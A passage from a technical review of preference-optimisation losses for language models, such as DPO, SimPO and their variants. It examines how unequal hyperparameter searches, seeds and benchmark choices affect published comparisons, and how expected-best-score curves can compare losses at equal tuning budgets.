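The search over γ probably doesn't explain the win on Mistral, though. The winning configuration had β = 2 and γ = 1, so γ/β was one half. This is the recommended ratio, and Gorbatovski and colleagues had used it on Llama 8B without any search. If they had also fixed the ratio on Mistral, they could have found the same model.

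SimPO has a real advantage on Arena-Hard here, but this may be because its answers are longer, not better. Correcting for length raised IPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.8% to 24.5% but slightly lowered SimPO's, from 23.3% to 23.1%. SimPO's answers were therefore probably longer than IPO's, and Arena-Hard, which doesn't correct for length, may have rewarded that.

On mathematics, SimPO scored lower than DPO despite a much larger hyperparameter search. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the search ranges allow 264 configurations for SimPO (11 values of β, six ratios of γ to β and four learning rates) and 24 for DPO. SimPO solved an average of 28.9% of problems across the six benchmarks, and DPO solved 30.2%. With the 14B model, for which Gorbatovski and colleagues added even smaller ratios of γ to β, the figures were 31.5% and 32.8%, and most of that gap came from a single benchmark, Minerva. SimPO's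 best β was 20 for both models, the highest value tried, so a higher β may work better.

### A nearly equal search with mixed results

*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposed retraining a model with DPO, replacing the usual reference model with one that has already been through preference training. DPO and SimPO were both baselines for this method, so the project did not depend on which of the two did better.

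Tuning had two stages. The first tried seven values of β for DPO and 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, all at a learning rate of 6e-7. The second tried four other learning rates with each loss's two best settings, bringing the totals to about 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO. If scores were independent and normally distributed, the five extra runs would raise SimPO's expected best score by 0.13 standard deviations, or about 0.7 points if the standard deviation were as large as 5 points.

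The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Best β for DPO | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) | SimPO's lead (points) | SimPO's lead on Arena-Hard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B base | 0.005 | 10.5 | 13.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | 0.005 | 24.8 | 34.7 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B instruct | 0.05 | 36.3 | 33.8 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B instruct | 0.01 | 52.2 | 51.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

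SimPO's 9.9-point lead on the Qwen base model is larger than any Meng and colleagues reported in their four original setups, and the extra runs can't explain it. On the instruct models, DPO was slightly ahead.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much the paired training responses vary in length. They trained the base models on the original UltraFeedback pairs, in which the length gap averaged 46.5% of the longer response. For the instruct models, they built new pairs from each model's own answers, and the average gap fell to 29.6% for Llama and 22.4% for Qwen. Averaging over length should help most when the gap is large. This explanation agrees with Meng and colleagues' finding that length averaging helped DPO on the Mistral base model but not on the instruct model.

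Tuning offers another explanation. DPO lost only on the two base models, where its best β was 0.005, the lowest value in the list, so it might have done better at 0.003 or 0.001. On both instruct models, its best β was inside the range. SimPO's best β was also at the edge of its range, at 2.5 for all four models, but its list contained only 2.0 and 2.5. I expect a lower β for DPO would recover some of the 9.9 points on Qwen but not all of them, because Gorbatovski and colleagues searched down to 0.001 and never improved DPO relative to SimPO by that much.

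The two matched searches have one model in common, the Llama 3.2 3B base model, which both groups fine-tuned on UltraChat and then trained on UltraFeedback. SimPO was 2.6 points ahead of DPO in Pan and colleagues' results and 0.9 points behind in Gorbatovski and colleagues' results. The 0.9-point gap is about the size of the noise, but noise alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two results. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the model for three passes at a low learning rate and sampled test answers at a temperature of 0.7, while Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned it for one pass at a higher rate and sampled at 0.9. Even with careful tuning, the order of two losses can depend on fine-tuning and sampling settings that are not part of either loss.

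### A search that favoured DPO

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) used preference training to improve mathematical reasoning. They took correct solutions to grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset and made the rejected responses by replacing the digits in a solution step with random ones. They then trained Falcon2-11B with four losses and measured the share of 1,319 test problems each model solved.

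| Training | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.43 |
| DPO | 58.91 |
| IPO | 56.40 |
| ORPO | 55.42 |
| KTO | 54.59 |

The paper describes the tuning of each method as extensive, but it searched over more hyperparameters for DPO. It tuned the learning rate, the optimiser, the number of passes over the data and β for DPO, but only β for IPO and KTO, which kept the learning rate chosen for DPO. KTO usually needs a higher learning rate than DPO, so its last place may be due more to the learning rate than to the loss.

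For ORPO, Lahlou and colleagues tried six values of λ and three learning rates (1e-8, 8e-8 and 8e-6). The best configuration had the lowest of each, λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 1e-8. Updates that small hardly change the model, so this configuration in effect skipped ORPO training, and it solved the same share of problems as the model with supervised fine-tuning only. A useful learning rate could lie in the untested hundredfold gap between 8e-8 and 8e-6.

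They also chose the settings by accuracy on the GSM8K test set, the same problems they used for the final scores. With 1,319 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so DPO's 2.5-point lead over IPO would be weak evidence even if the two losses had been searched equally. The experiment shows that the confound can also favour the older loss, since the method a team knows best or tunes first tends to get the better settings.

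### One setting for every loss

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants without tuning each loss. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model on preference pairs built from GSM8K's training problems, using five random seeds per loss. All 100 runs used the same code, data and optimiser. DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems on average. No variant did significantly better, and only SimPO did significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

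Li reports using each loss's published default hyperparameters, but lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. That β is a common default for DPO, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β of at least 2 for SimPO.

The low β raises SimPO's target margin, which is γ/β. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the target is 0.5, so a typical token of the preferred response should be about 1.6 times as likely as one of the rejected response. With Li's values, the target is 5 and the factor is e⁵, or about 148. No sensible language model can reach that, so training keeps pushing to widen the margin on every pair.

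The gradient weights show the same problem. Suppose the preferred response trails by 0.5 in one pair and leads by 0.5 in another. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.50, so training gives more weight to the pair that the model ranks wrongly. With Li's values, the weights are 0.63 and 0.61, so training treats the two pairs almost equally. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, SimPO's win rate had already collapsed at a target of 3.

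Li's result for SimPO therefore reflects a bad setting rather than the quality of the loss. AlphaPO, which also averages over length, came second to last at 41.7% and may have had the same problem if it ran with the same β. Li argues that tuning each variant probably wouldn't change the overall conclusion, since none of the 19 won. But we would expect an untuned variant to fail whether or not its loss could win with tuning.

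### How large an improvement could the study have found?

Li compared 19 variants with DPO. If all the losses were equally good and the tests were independent, at least one variant would look significantly better than DPO about 38% of the time at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and lowers it to 0.0026. This makes false discoveries rare, but it also makes real differences harder to detect.

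ORPO averaged 53.9%, 4.1 points above DPO, with a p-value of 0.013, which is significant at the usual threshold but not at the corrected one. Given the variation between seeds that Li reports, ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to be significant. DPOP led by 3.9 points and also missed the corrected threshold.

Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but the reported standard deviations don't support this. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. If another loss varied as much and was truly 1 point better, the corrected test would detect the difference about 1% of the time. The true difference would have to be nearly 8 points for an 80% chance of detection. Most leads reported in papers on new losses are smaller than that, so Li's study could have missed them even if they were real.

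The seeds may also not have varied the training as intended. Li found that the software that shuffles the training data ignored the seed, and for 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss. Yet the test scores varied between runs for all 20 losses, and it is unclear why they would if the runs were identical.

After fixing the fault, Li retrained four of the losses with three seeds each. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and the worst IPO run was 2.4 points above the best DPO run. Three seeds on one benchmark are limited evidence, but this result does not fit well with Li's estimate that the choice of loss function changes the score by about 1 point. ORPO's 4.1-point lead may also be real. Its loss includes supervised training on the preferred response, and supervised fine-tuning alone reached 54.4% in the same reruns, more than any of the four preference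 losses. If ORPO's lead is real, it came from the supervised term and not from a better way of using preferences.

The differences also depend heavily on the benchmark. Among five methods, including DPO and SimPO, the gap between best and worst was 19.3 points on GSM8K but 0.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. SimPO ranked last on GSM8K and second on MATH.

### SimPO's first place at 7B

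In Li's experiments, SimPO had the lowest score of the offline methods at the three smaller model sizes. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it beat DPO, solving 85.8% of the GSM8K problems to DPO's 83.9%. Li concludes that the best loss depends on model size.

The 2-point lead is about 26 problems out of 1,319, or roughly 1.4 standard errors. Each loss gives exactly the same score with every seed at this size, which suggests that the shuffling fault affected these runs too. The result is therefore based on effectively one run per loss.

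SimPO's first place also depends on how the answers are scored. The main score requires the final answer in a set format. Under a more lenient rule for finding the answer, SimPO solved 81.0%, behind DPO (85.0%), IPO and KTO. Li attributes SimPO's success at 7B to well-formatted answers, which fits these results better than improved reasoning does.

Li gave SimPO the same β, γ and learning rate at every model size. Even if the reversal is real, it shows only that SimPO with these settings does badly on small models and well on a larger one. Mahadik and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between configurations of DPO alone. SimPO would have to be tuned at each size to tell whether the loss itself suits large models better.

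### What each design can show

A fixed setting shows what happens to someone who uses these values without tuning. It also leaves more compute for repeated runs. Li's 100 runs with 20 losses took about 30 GPU-hours, while a single configuration in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments took between 24 and 48, with larger models and older chips. But the results apply only to the chosen values, and giving every loss the same β is not neutral, as SimPO's result at 1.5B shows.

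An older study by Saeidi and colleagues has the same weakness. It compared DPO with several of its variants and, according to Lahlou and colleagues, found that DPO did better on a variety of tasks. But Gorbatovski and colleagues report that the study kept β fixed and used models of only one size. Its result is therefore evidence about DPO at that β, and adds little to the case that DPO is the better loss.

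A matched search can show what each loss achieves when it is tuned with some effort, which is closer to what "better" means in a paper. But the best settings may lie outside the ranges searched. On Mistral 7B, six of the eight losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues compared did best at the lowest learning rate in the search. They also trained each configuration only once, so a gap of one or two points between the best configurations could disappear with another seed. The 5-point gap between pairwise and pointwise losses is more reliable, because it appears across four losses on each side and in the three best configurations of each.

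Rankings still depend on the setup even when there are many runs. Li mentions a study by Spangher and colleagues (2025) that tested 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, about 200 each on average, all at one model size. Such a search can rank the algorithms well for that size and still give the wrong order for a larger model.

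## Do losses with fewer hyperparameters avoid the problem?

Losses with fewer hyperparameters avoid part of the problem. If a loss has nothing extra to tune, researchers have no reason to search more settings for it than for the baseline. But a constant in the formula may have been chosen in an earlier search on the same benchmarks, and every loss still has a learning rate to tune.

The ξ-DPO, IRPO and SimPER losses have fewer hyperparameters than the SimPO loss. β-DPO, γ-PO and RMiPO keep β or γ but use a rule to set its value for each preference pair.

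### One threshold in place of β and γ

Fan and colleagues designed ξ-DPO because SimPO's β and γ are hard to set together. A large β filters out pairs that the model already ranks well and strengthens training on wrongly ranked ones. If the rejected response leads by 0.5 in average log-probability and γ is 0, raising β from 2 to 10 increases the gradient with respect to that lead from 1.5 to 9.9. Changing β therefore affects both kinds of pair, and the right γ depends on β and the data.

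To remove β, Fan and colleagues first replace SimPO's logistic loss with the squared distance between the reward gap and γ. They then divide both rewards by the size of their sum. Since β multiplies every reward, it cancels, leaving a ratio $m$ between −1 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\xi\text{-DPO}} = \text{LeakyReLU}(\xi - m)^2, \quad m = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}$$

Here $a$ is a response's average log-probability per token, and ξ is the target for the ratio. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero, so a pair that has already passed the target has little influence. For the invented pair, partway through training, $m$ is (−1.90 + 1.64)/3.54 = −0.07. A target of 0.35 means the rejected response's average log-probability should be about twice as far below zero as the preferred one's.

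The researcher sets the target ξ from the data before training, by computing $m$ for every pair and taking a high quantile. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile for "low-gap" data, which a strong reward model labelled, and the 99.9th for "high-gap" data from a weaker one.

This rule doesn't fully determine ξ, because the gaps don't determine which percentile to use. Two of the four datasets contain Llama-3 responses and have almost the same gap distribution, with 95th percentiles of 0.33 and 0.35. Yet the rule sets ξ to 0.90 for the first and 0.35 for the second, because different reward models labelled them. A poor setting of one hyperparameter can do as much harm as poor settings of two. On the second dataset, moving from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile cut the length-controlled win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, below the untrained model's 24.0%.

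### A margin learned from the data

DPO keeps the trained model close to the reference model, which is a handicap if the reference model is poor. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, instead regularise towards a "winning policy", the unknown process that wrote the preferred responses. They also subtract from the reward of any response that the process behind the rejected ones would be likely to write. The same algebra that produces DPO then gives

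$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(s_w - s_l) - \beta(\ell_w - \ell_l)\big)$$

where $s$ is a response's log-probability, as before, and $\ell$ comes from a discriminator, a second model trained to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. If the discriminator gives the preferred response an 80% chance of being a preferred one and the rejected response 30%, the log-odds $\ell$ are 1.39 and −0.85. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.22. The discriminator thus replaces SimPO's hand-set γ. A second version of IRPO averages over response length.

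IRPO has one loss-specific hyperparameter, β, and Jang and colleagues tried three values of it, as they did for DPO. Their results table also lists how many hyperparameters each loss has, which helps readers but is a poor measure of how many settings they tried. KTO is listed with three hyperparameters, but they kept two of them at 1, so they tried three settings per learning rate. For ORPO, which is listed with one, they tried four.

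Two losses with the same number of hyperparameters can still require different amounts of compute. With the discriminator, an IRPO run took 3.7 hours on 16 GPUs, while a DPO run took 2.0. In the 11 hours needed to try three values of β with IRPO, researchers could have tried five with DPO. The hyperparameter count also leaves out decisions about the discriminator. Jang and colleagues trained a full-size one in advance for the Mistral models, but a smaller one alongside the main model for Llama-3.

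IRPO's headline gain of 15.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 is in raw win rate on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where its answers were twice as long as DPO's. The length-controlled gain was 2.7 points. The length-averaged version of IRPO beat DPO on length-controlled win rate in all four setups, by 2.3 to 5.7 points, and a difference in the number of hyperparameters can't explain that. However, it had a lower win rate than DPO on Arena-Hard in both Llama-3 setups.

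### Nothing to tune but the learning rate

SimPER's formula contains no adjustable number:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = -e^{s_w/n_w} + e^{s_l/n_l}$$

Each exponential is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. This is the inverse of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For the invented pair, the two terms are 0.150 and 0.194, so the loss is 0.044.

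The published formula implicitly sets a β in the exponents to 1, which may or may not be a good choice. ORPO and ASFT also had an implicit β of 1, and Gorbatovski and colleagues improved both by tuning it.

Different groups have reported different results for SimPER, even though it has so few hyperparameters to set. The table shows length-controlled win rates for Mistral-7B-Instruct, including results from *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

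| Paper | SimPER (%) | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 24.3 | 20.3 | 30.2 |
| Jang and colleagues | 24.5 | 25.4 | 32.8 |
| Liao and colleagues | 37.8 | 26.8 | 32.1 |

SimPER scores well below SimPO in two papers and well above it in the third. Training data may explain some of this, since the first two papers used pairs built from Mistral's own answers, while Liao and colleagues describe using the original UltraFeedback pairs. But Jang and colleagues also used UltraFeedback for the Mistral base model, and there the two papers still report 13.2% and 22.4% for SimPER, although both give the same range of learning rates. Liao and colleagues mention that SimPER's training is not very stable in practice, which may partly explain the gap.

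### A different value for each pair

Wu and colleagues proposed β-DPO in 2024 after finding that the best β depends on the data. In results of theirs that Fan and colleagues reprint, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered DPO's win rate from 43% to 33% on low-gap pairs but raised it from 7% to 31% on high-gap ones. β-DPO therefore adjusts β during training:

$$\beta_i = \beta_0\,[1 + \alpha(M_i - M_0)]$$

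$M_i$ is the current DPO reward gap and $M_0$ is a reference level. With $\beta_0 = 0.1$ and α = 0.6, a pair whose gap is 0.5 above the reference level gets a β of 0.13. Another hyperparameter, ρ, controls a filter for outlying pairs. Liao and colleagues list a search range that fixes $\beta_0$ at 0.1 but includes four values of α and six of ρ. That makes 24 combinations, against three for plain DPO, so the method needs a larger search even though it was meant to make β easier to set.

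γ-PO, from Sun and colleagues, adjusts the margin instead and can be added to either DPO or SimPO. Pairs that the model already separates clearly get a larger margin, and ambiguous pairs, whose labels are more likely to be wrong, get a smaller one. The average margin stays at a chosen value $\gamma_0$, and a penalty with weight τ keeps the individual margins close to it. As τ grows, all the margins approach $\gamma_0$, and the SimPO version becomes ordinary SimPO. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that τ is an additional hyperparameter with a significant effect and hope to remove it in later work.

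RMiPO, from Liao and colleagues, also sets a margin for each pair:

$$\gamma_i = 0.3 + 1.3\,e^{-\max(0,\,\Delta_{\text{pmi}})}$$

The signal is pointwise mutual information, which is a response's log-probability with the prompt minus its log-probability without it. $\Delta_{\text{pmi}}$ is the preferred response's value minus the rejected one's. The margin is 1.6 when this difference is zero or negative, 0.78 when it is 1, and 0.36 when it is 3. The rest of the formula is the same as SimPO's, with β fixed at 2.

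Liao and colleagues adapt γ but not β because they argue that β only rescales the gradient and cannot change where training converges. This is mistaken, since β also appears inside the logistic function and so changes how much each pair counts relative to the others. They concede that β has to be within a reasonable range.

γ-PO gives larger margins to clear pairs, while RMiPO gives larger margins to unclear ones. Both rules could be right because they measure clarity differently. But both papers report gains over SimPO with opposite rules, which is a reason to ask whether the rules produced those gains.

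### The remaining choices

| Loss | Searched or set for each model or dataset | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| ξ-DPO | percentile (95th or 99.9th), learning rate | slope of LeakyReLU |
| IRPO | β, learning rate, length averaging, discriminator's size and training schedule | discriminator's learning rate (same as the main model's) |
| SimPER | learning rate | implicit β of 1, no margin |
| β-DPO | α, ρ, learning rate | $\beta_0$ = 0.1 |
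| γ-PO | β, $\gamma_0$, τ, learning rate | 256 reward gaps per calculation (some from a queue of recent pairs), 20 solver steps |
| RMiPO | learning rate | β = 2, margin limits of 0.3 and 1.6, exponential curve |

Every row includes the learning rate. Fan and colleagues took the rates for ξ-DPO from AlphaDPO, an earlier loss with a margin for each pair, and used a different rate for each of the three base models. This avoided a search, but the best rates for ξ-DPO could be different. Jang and colleagues searched for a rate for each loss, as did Liao and colleagues.

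The constants in the last column may come from unreported tuning. If a team scores several designs on AlpacaEval 2 during development and publishes the best one with its constants fixed, luck inflates the score as much as it would in a reported search of the same size, but the paper lists only one configuration.

RMiPO's margin limits, 0.3 and 1.6, come from SimPO's search range. They are also the best values of γ that Meng and colleagues found for the instruct and base versions of Mistral-7B, respectively. RMiPO's main results use the same four models as SimPO's and the same benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, so these limits already reflect earlier tuning on that benchmark.

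Liao and colleagues also compared seven variants of RMiPO with different curves and limits on AlpacaEval 2. The published variant came second on both models tested. Limits of 0 and 2 beat it by 0.4 points on Mistral and 1.3 on Llama-3, so Liao and colleagues did not simply pick the highest-scoring limits. But the exponential curve was the best of the four options they tried.

Fan and colleagues tested several percentiles for ξ-DPO on two of their four datasets, and on both, the percentile they adopted had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score. If these tests influenced their choice, the other two datasets are the fairer check, and there ξ-DPO still beat SimPO by 3.3 and 3.0 points. Sun and colleagues tuned γ-PO's τ more openly. They used values of 3, 10 and 20 for different models, and they show that 20 gave the best results for Gemma 2 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the benchmarks they report.

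### Gains and search ranges

The table shows leads in length-controlled win rate, in points. The numbers of combinations come from the listed ranges and exclude the learning rate.

| Loss | Combinations: new loss | SimPO | DPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct: lead over SimPO | over DPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: lead over SimPO | over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ-DPO | 2 | 24 | 3 | 3.0 | 12.9 | 3.3 | 6.9 |
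| IRPO, length-averaged | 3 | 18 | 3 | −4.8 | 2.6 | −2.2 | 2.3 |
| γ-PO with SimPO | not listed | 12 | 3 | 1.9 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 8.6 |
| β-DPO, as run by Sun and colleagues | unclear | 12 | 3 | −6.0 | 0.8 | −6.1 | 1.4 |
| RMiPO | 1 | 24 | 3 | 6.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 8.8 |

β-DPO's search is unclear because the range that Sun and colleagues print for it includes a γ, which the loss does not have, and matches AlphaDPO's range. Its gains over DPO are within the noise. So are γ-PO's gains over SimPO on these two models, though on Qwen 2.5 7B it led by 5.7 points. On Mistral, γ-PO used a $\gamma_0$ of 0.15, while the lowest γ listed for SimPO was 0.3, so SimPO may have missed a value that would have helped it too.

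ξ-DPO and RMiPO beat SimPO despite far smaller listed searches, so the usual form of the confound can't explain their leads. For RMiPO, though, there is another explanation. Liao and colleagues describe tuning each baseline extensively, but their scores for DPO, IPO, KTO, CPO, SLiC-HF and SimPO in four setups equal those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal, in all 24 cases. New training runs would almost never reproduce that many scores exactly, so the baseline numbers probably come from the earlier paper. RMiPO's lead would then include any difference in data, software or evaluation between the two projects.

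One of RMiPO's own variants supports this. It keeps the margin between 1.0 and 1.2, which makes the loss nearly the same as SimPO with γ around 1.1. It scored 36.9% on Mistral and 47.5% on Llama-3, which is 4.8 and 2.8 points above the SimPO baseline. The adaptive margin can therefore account for only about 1.2 points of RMiPO's 6.0-point gain over SimPO on Mistral, and 1.6 points of its 4.4-point gain on Llama-3.

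### Do the fixed values carry over?

Someone who only wants a good model has little reason to care how the inventors found their constants. If the constants work on new models and data, they save the user a hyperparameter search. On Jang and colleagues' hardware, SimPO's 18 combinations took 27 hours, while a single run took an hour and a half. This saving is useful even if the loss's best result is no better than SimPO's, and it resembles the ease of tuning that Ahrabian and colleagues looked for. But the constants have to be shown to work on models and data that weren't used to choose them.

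Fan and colleagues ran a test close to this. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that already wrote database queries and trained it on new preference pairs. They set ξ to 0.26 using the 95th-percentile rule, reused the learning rate from their Mistral runs, and kept SimPO's original settings. The share of correct queries rose from 51.0% to 69.0% with ξ-DPO and to 68.7% with SimPO. Both losses worked without a new hyperparameter search, even though SimPO has an extra hyperparameter.

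Liao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, without tuning RMiPO's margin for it. The model trained with RMiPO ranked the preferred response higher in 64.8% of test pairs on average, compared with 61.8% for DPO. This is modest evidence that the constants transfer, because the test measures how the model ranks existing responses, not the quality of the answers it generates.

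The percentile rule is harder to apply to a dataset of unknown origin. The user would not know which reward model had labelled the pairs, and could not tell from the gaps alone whether to use the 95th percentile or the 99.9th. The safe course would be to train with both and compare the results on held-out prompts.

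## How can losses be compared at an equal tuning budget?

Tuning budgets can be equal in at least five senses, and a comparison that is equal in one is often unequal in another. Researchers can plot each loss's expected best score against the number of runs instead of relying on a single budget. They can usually compute this curve from runs they already have. However, the curve depends on the ranges they search, and a typical preference-optimisation grid is too small to estimate it well.

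Most of the work on this problem comes from other parts of machine learning, where runs are cheaper.

### What should be equal?

With the learning rate fixed for now, DPO has one hyperparameter to tune (β) and SimPO has two (β and γ). On Jang and colleagues' hardware, a DPO run took 2 hours and a SimPO run took 1.5 hours.

| What is equal | DPO | SimPO | Which loss benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs (12 each) | 12 values of β | 3 values of β with 4 of γ | DPO, in a grid search |
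| Values per hyperparameter (4 each) | 4 runs | 16 runs | SimPO |
| Compute (24 hours each) | 12 runs | 16 runs | SimPO, because its runs are shorter |
| Search volume | one range | two ranges, multiplied together | depends on the unit of measurement |
| Human effort | years of published experience | mostly its inventors' own work | depends on whose effort counts |

If both losses get the same number of grid-search runs, DPO can search β much more finely because SimPO must also search γ. Random search reduces this advantage, since 12 random draws give each loss 12 different values of β. With random search, SimPO loses nothing by having γ if γ hardly matters. If both hyperparameters matter, good configurations are rarer and SimPO needs more runs to find one. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) accept that equal runs favour methods with fewer hyperparameters. They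 call this fair because practitioners face the same difficulty.

Trying the same number of values for each hyperparameter gives losses with more hyperparameters a larger tuning budget, because each added hyperparameter multiplies the number of runs, as α did for R-DPO.

Equal compute is closer to what users pay for. In the same 24 hours, users could complete only six runs of IRPO with its discriminator. But running times depend on the implementation. For example, the reference model's log-probabilities never change, so a team can compute them once and reuse them in every DPO run.

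Equal search volume has no clear meaning for losses with different numbers of hyperparameters. Search volume is the product of the widths of the ranges, so it is a length for one hyperparameter and an area for two, and these have no common unit. In Meng and colleagues' lists, DPO's β spans a factor of 10, while SimPO's β spans a factor of 1.25 and its γ a factor of 5.3. Measured in factors of ten, DPO's volume is 1 and SimPO's is 0.10 × 0.73 = 0.07, or 7% as large. Measured in doublings, DPO's volume is 3.3 and SimPO's is 0.32 × 2.4 = 0.78, or 23% as large.

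Human effort may matter most, but it is the hardest to count. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, point out that researchers usually cannot measure how much past experience has narrowed the hyperparameter ranges for a popular method. DPO benefits from years of such experience, but the inventors of a new loss may have spent months learning how it behaves and only a few days on the baseline. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers for language models, warns that default settings can weaken the baseline and that settings borrowed from the baseline can weaken the new method.

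A comparison with unequal budgets can still be informative if the method with the smaller budget wins, because, as Dodge and colleagues explain, giving it more runs would not reverse the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method or the budget. ξ-DPO's lead over SimPO, with 2 listed combinations against 24, is therefore more informative than SimPO's original lead over DPO, with 48 configurations against 12. But this reasoning holds only if the budgets include earlier tuning, such as any tests Fan and colleagues may have run to choose ξ-DPO's two percentiles.

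### The search range is prior knowledge

A range expresses a belief about where the good values are, and a correct belief can replace many runs. If a share p of the search space gives good results, the chance that k random runs include at least one good configuration is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If the good region fills 5% of the search space (p = 5%), random search needs 45 runs for a 90% chance of sampling it at least once. If someone who knows the loss well halves the ranges of two hyperparameters without cutting into the good region, its share rises to 20% and 11 runs are enough. A count of the tuning budget would not show the 34 runs that this knowledge saved. If the narrower ranges exclude the good region, the search cannot find it, however many runs it uses.

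Prabhu Teja S and colleagues define an optimiser as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its hyperparameters. Two of Adam's hyperparameters, for instance, should be close to 1, so one can draw each as 1 − 10ᶜ, with c uniform between −10 and −1. Under this definition, DPO with β between 0.01 and 0.1 would be a different method from DPO with β between 0.001 and 0.1. The difference matters because only the wider range includes the best values of β that Gorbatovski and colleagues found, which were 0.003 for one model and 0.005 for another.

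The definition creates an incentive to publish very narrow ranges. Lourie, Cho and He (2023) note in *Show Your Work with Confidence* that any model tunes faster if its search space is small enough. A range of one value would need no tuning. The remedy is to fix the ranges and then test the loss on models and datasets that were not used to choose them. A loss whose ranges fit only its inventors' setups should then do badly.

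### The expected best score at a budget

A comparison at 12 runs doesn't show how the losses compare at 3 or 48. Dodge and colleagues therefore proposed plotting the expected best score against the number of runs. The calculation uses the scores from one completed random search and, unlike the earlier calculation with normal draws, doesn't assume that the scores follow a particular distribution.

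In an invented example, loss A scores 20, 21, 22 and 23 in four runs, and loss B scores 10, 14, 22 and 25. Someone who does only one of these runs will get an average score of 21.5 with A and 17.75 with B. Someone who does two could get any of six pairs. For B, the best scores in the six pairs are 14, 22, 22, 25, 25 and 25, which average 22.17. For A, the best scores average 22.33.

For larger searches there is a formula. Sort the N scores from lowest to highest, and call the i-th lowest $v_{(i)}$. This score is the best in a set of k runs when the other k − 1 all come from the i − 1 scores below it. Dividing the number of such sets by the number of all sets of size k gives the weight of each score:

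$$\hat U_k=\sum_{i=k}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}\,v_{(i)}$$

For k = 3 and N = 4, the second-highest score has a weight of 1/4 and the highest has 3/4, so Loss B's expected best score is (22 + 3 × 25)/4 = 24.25.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, derived this version, in which no run can appear twice in a set. The original estimator by Dodge and colleagues draws with replacement, so the same run can appear several times:

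$$\hat V_k=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^k-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^k\right]v_{(i)}$$

The two estimators give these results for the example:

| Runs | A, without replacement | B, without replacement | A, with replacement | B, with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.50 | 17.75 | 21.50 | 17.75 |
| 2 | 22.33 | 22.17 | 22.13 | 21.06 |
| 3 | 22.75 | 24.25 | 22.44 | 22.67 |
| 4 | 23.00 | 25.00 | 22.62 | 23.54 |

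A is the better choice for one or two runs, and B for three or four. Reporting only the best of four runs would show B ahead by 2 points, which doesn't help a reader who can do only one run.

Dodge and colleagues found a reversal like this in real data. They ran 50 random configurations of two text classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 runs, and the network did better with larger budgets.

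The curve can also reveal tuning that a paper did not report. When the same researchers tuned a published question-answering model by random search, they needed 55 runs, or 18 GPU-days, before its expected best score matched the published one. They concluded that the model's developers had relied on extensive tuning or good intuition that they did not report. One could test a preference-optimisation loss the same way by searching its published ranges and counting the runs needed to reach its published win rate.

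### Bias, noise and too few runs

Drawing with replacement gives estimates that are too low on average, because a repeated draw uses up part of the budget without adding a new score. Tang and colleagues proved this for every budget above one run, as long as the scores vary. In the example, the estimate for B after all four runs is 23.54, although the best of those runs scored 25.

The bias lowers the estimate more for the loss with more variable scores, which here is B. At three runs, this shrinks B's lead from 1.5 points to 0.2. Tang and colleagues show that the bias can even reverse a ranking. They fitted distributions to real tuning results for two document classifiers, one of which was harder to tune but better after enough runs, and then simulated searches of 25 runs. At budgets of 20 to 25 runs, the average estimate with replacement put the wrong classifier ahead.

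Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) defend the original estimator in a reply, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. It is biased but varies less from one search to the next than the unbiased estimator, and its average squared error was smaller in their simulations. They also drew searches of 15 to 30 runs from 100 real runs of two classifiers, and the unbiased estimator picked the worse classifier more often. At the full budget, the unbiased estimator is the highest observed score, which depends heavily on one lucky run.

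That test suited the low-variance estimator because one classifier was ahead at every budget. The bias is more dangerous where the curves cross, as they may when one loss has an extra hyperparameter. The version without replacement also suits the grids in preference-optimisation papers better. For a completed grid, it gives the exact average result of trying k different configurations from it at random, taking the measured scores as given.

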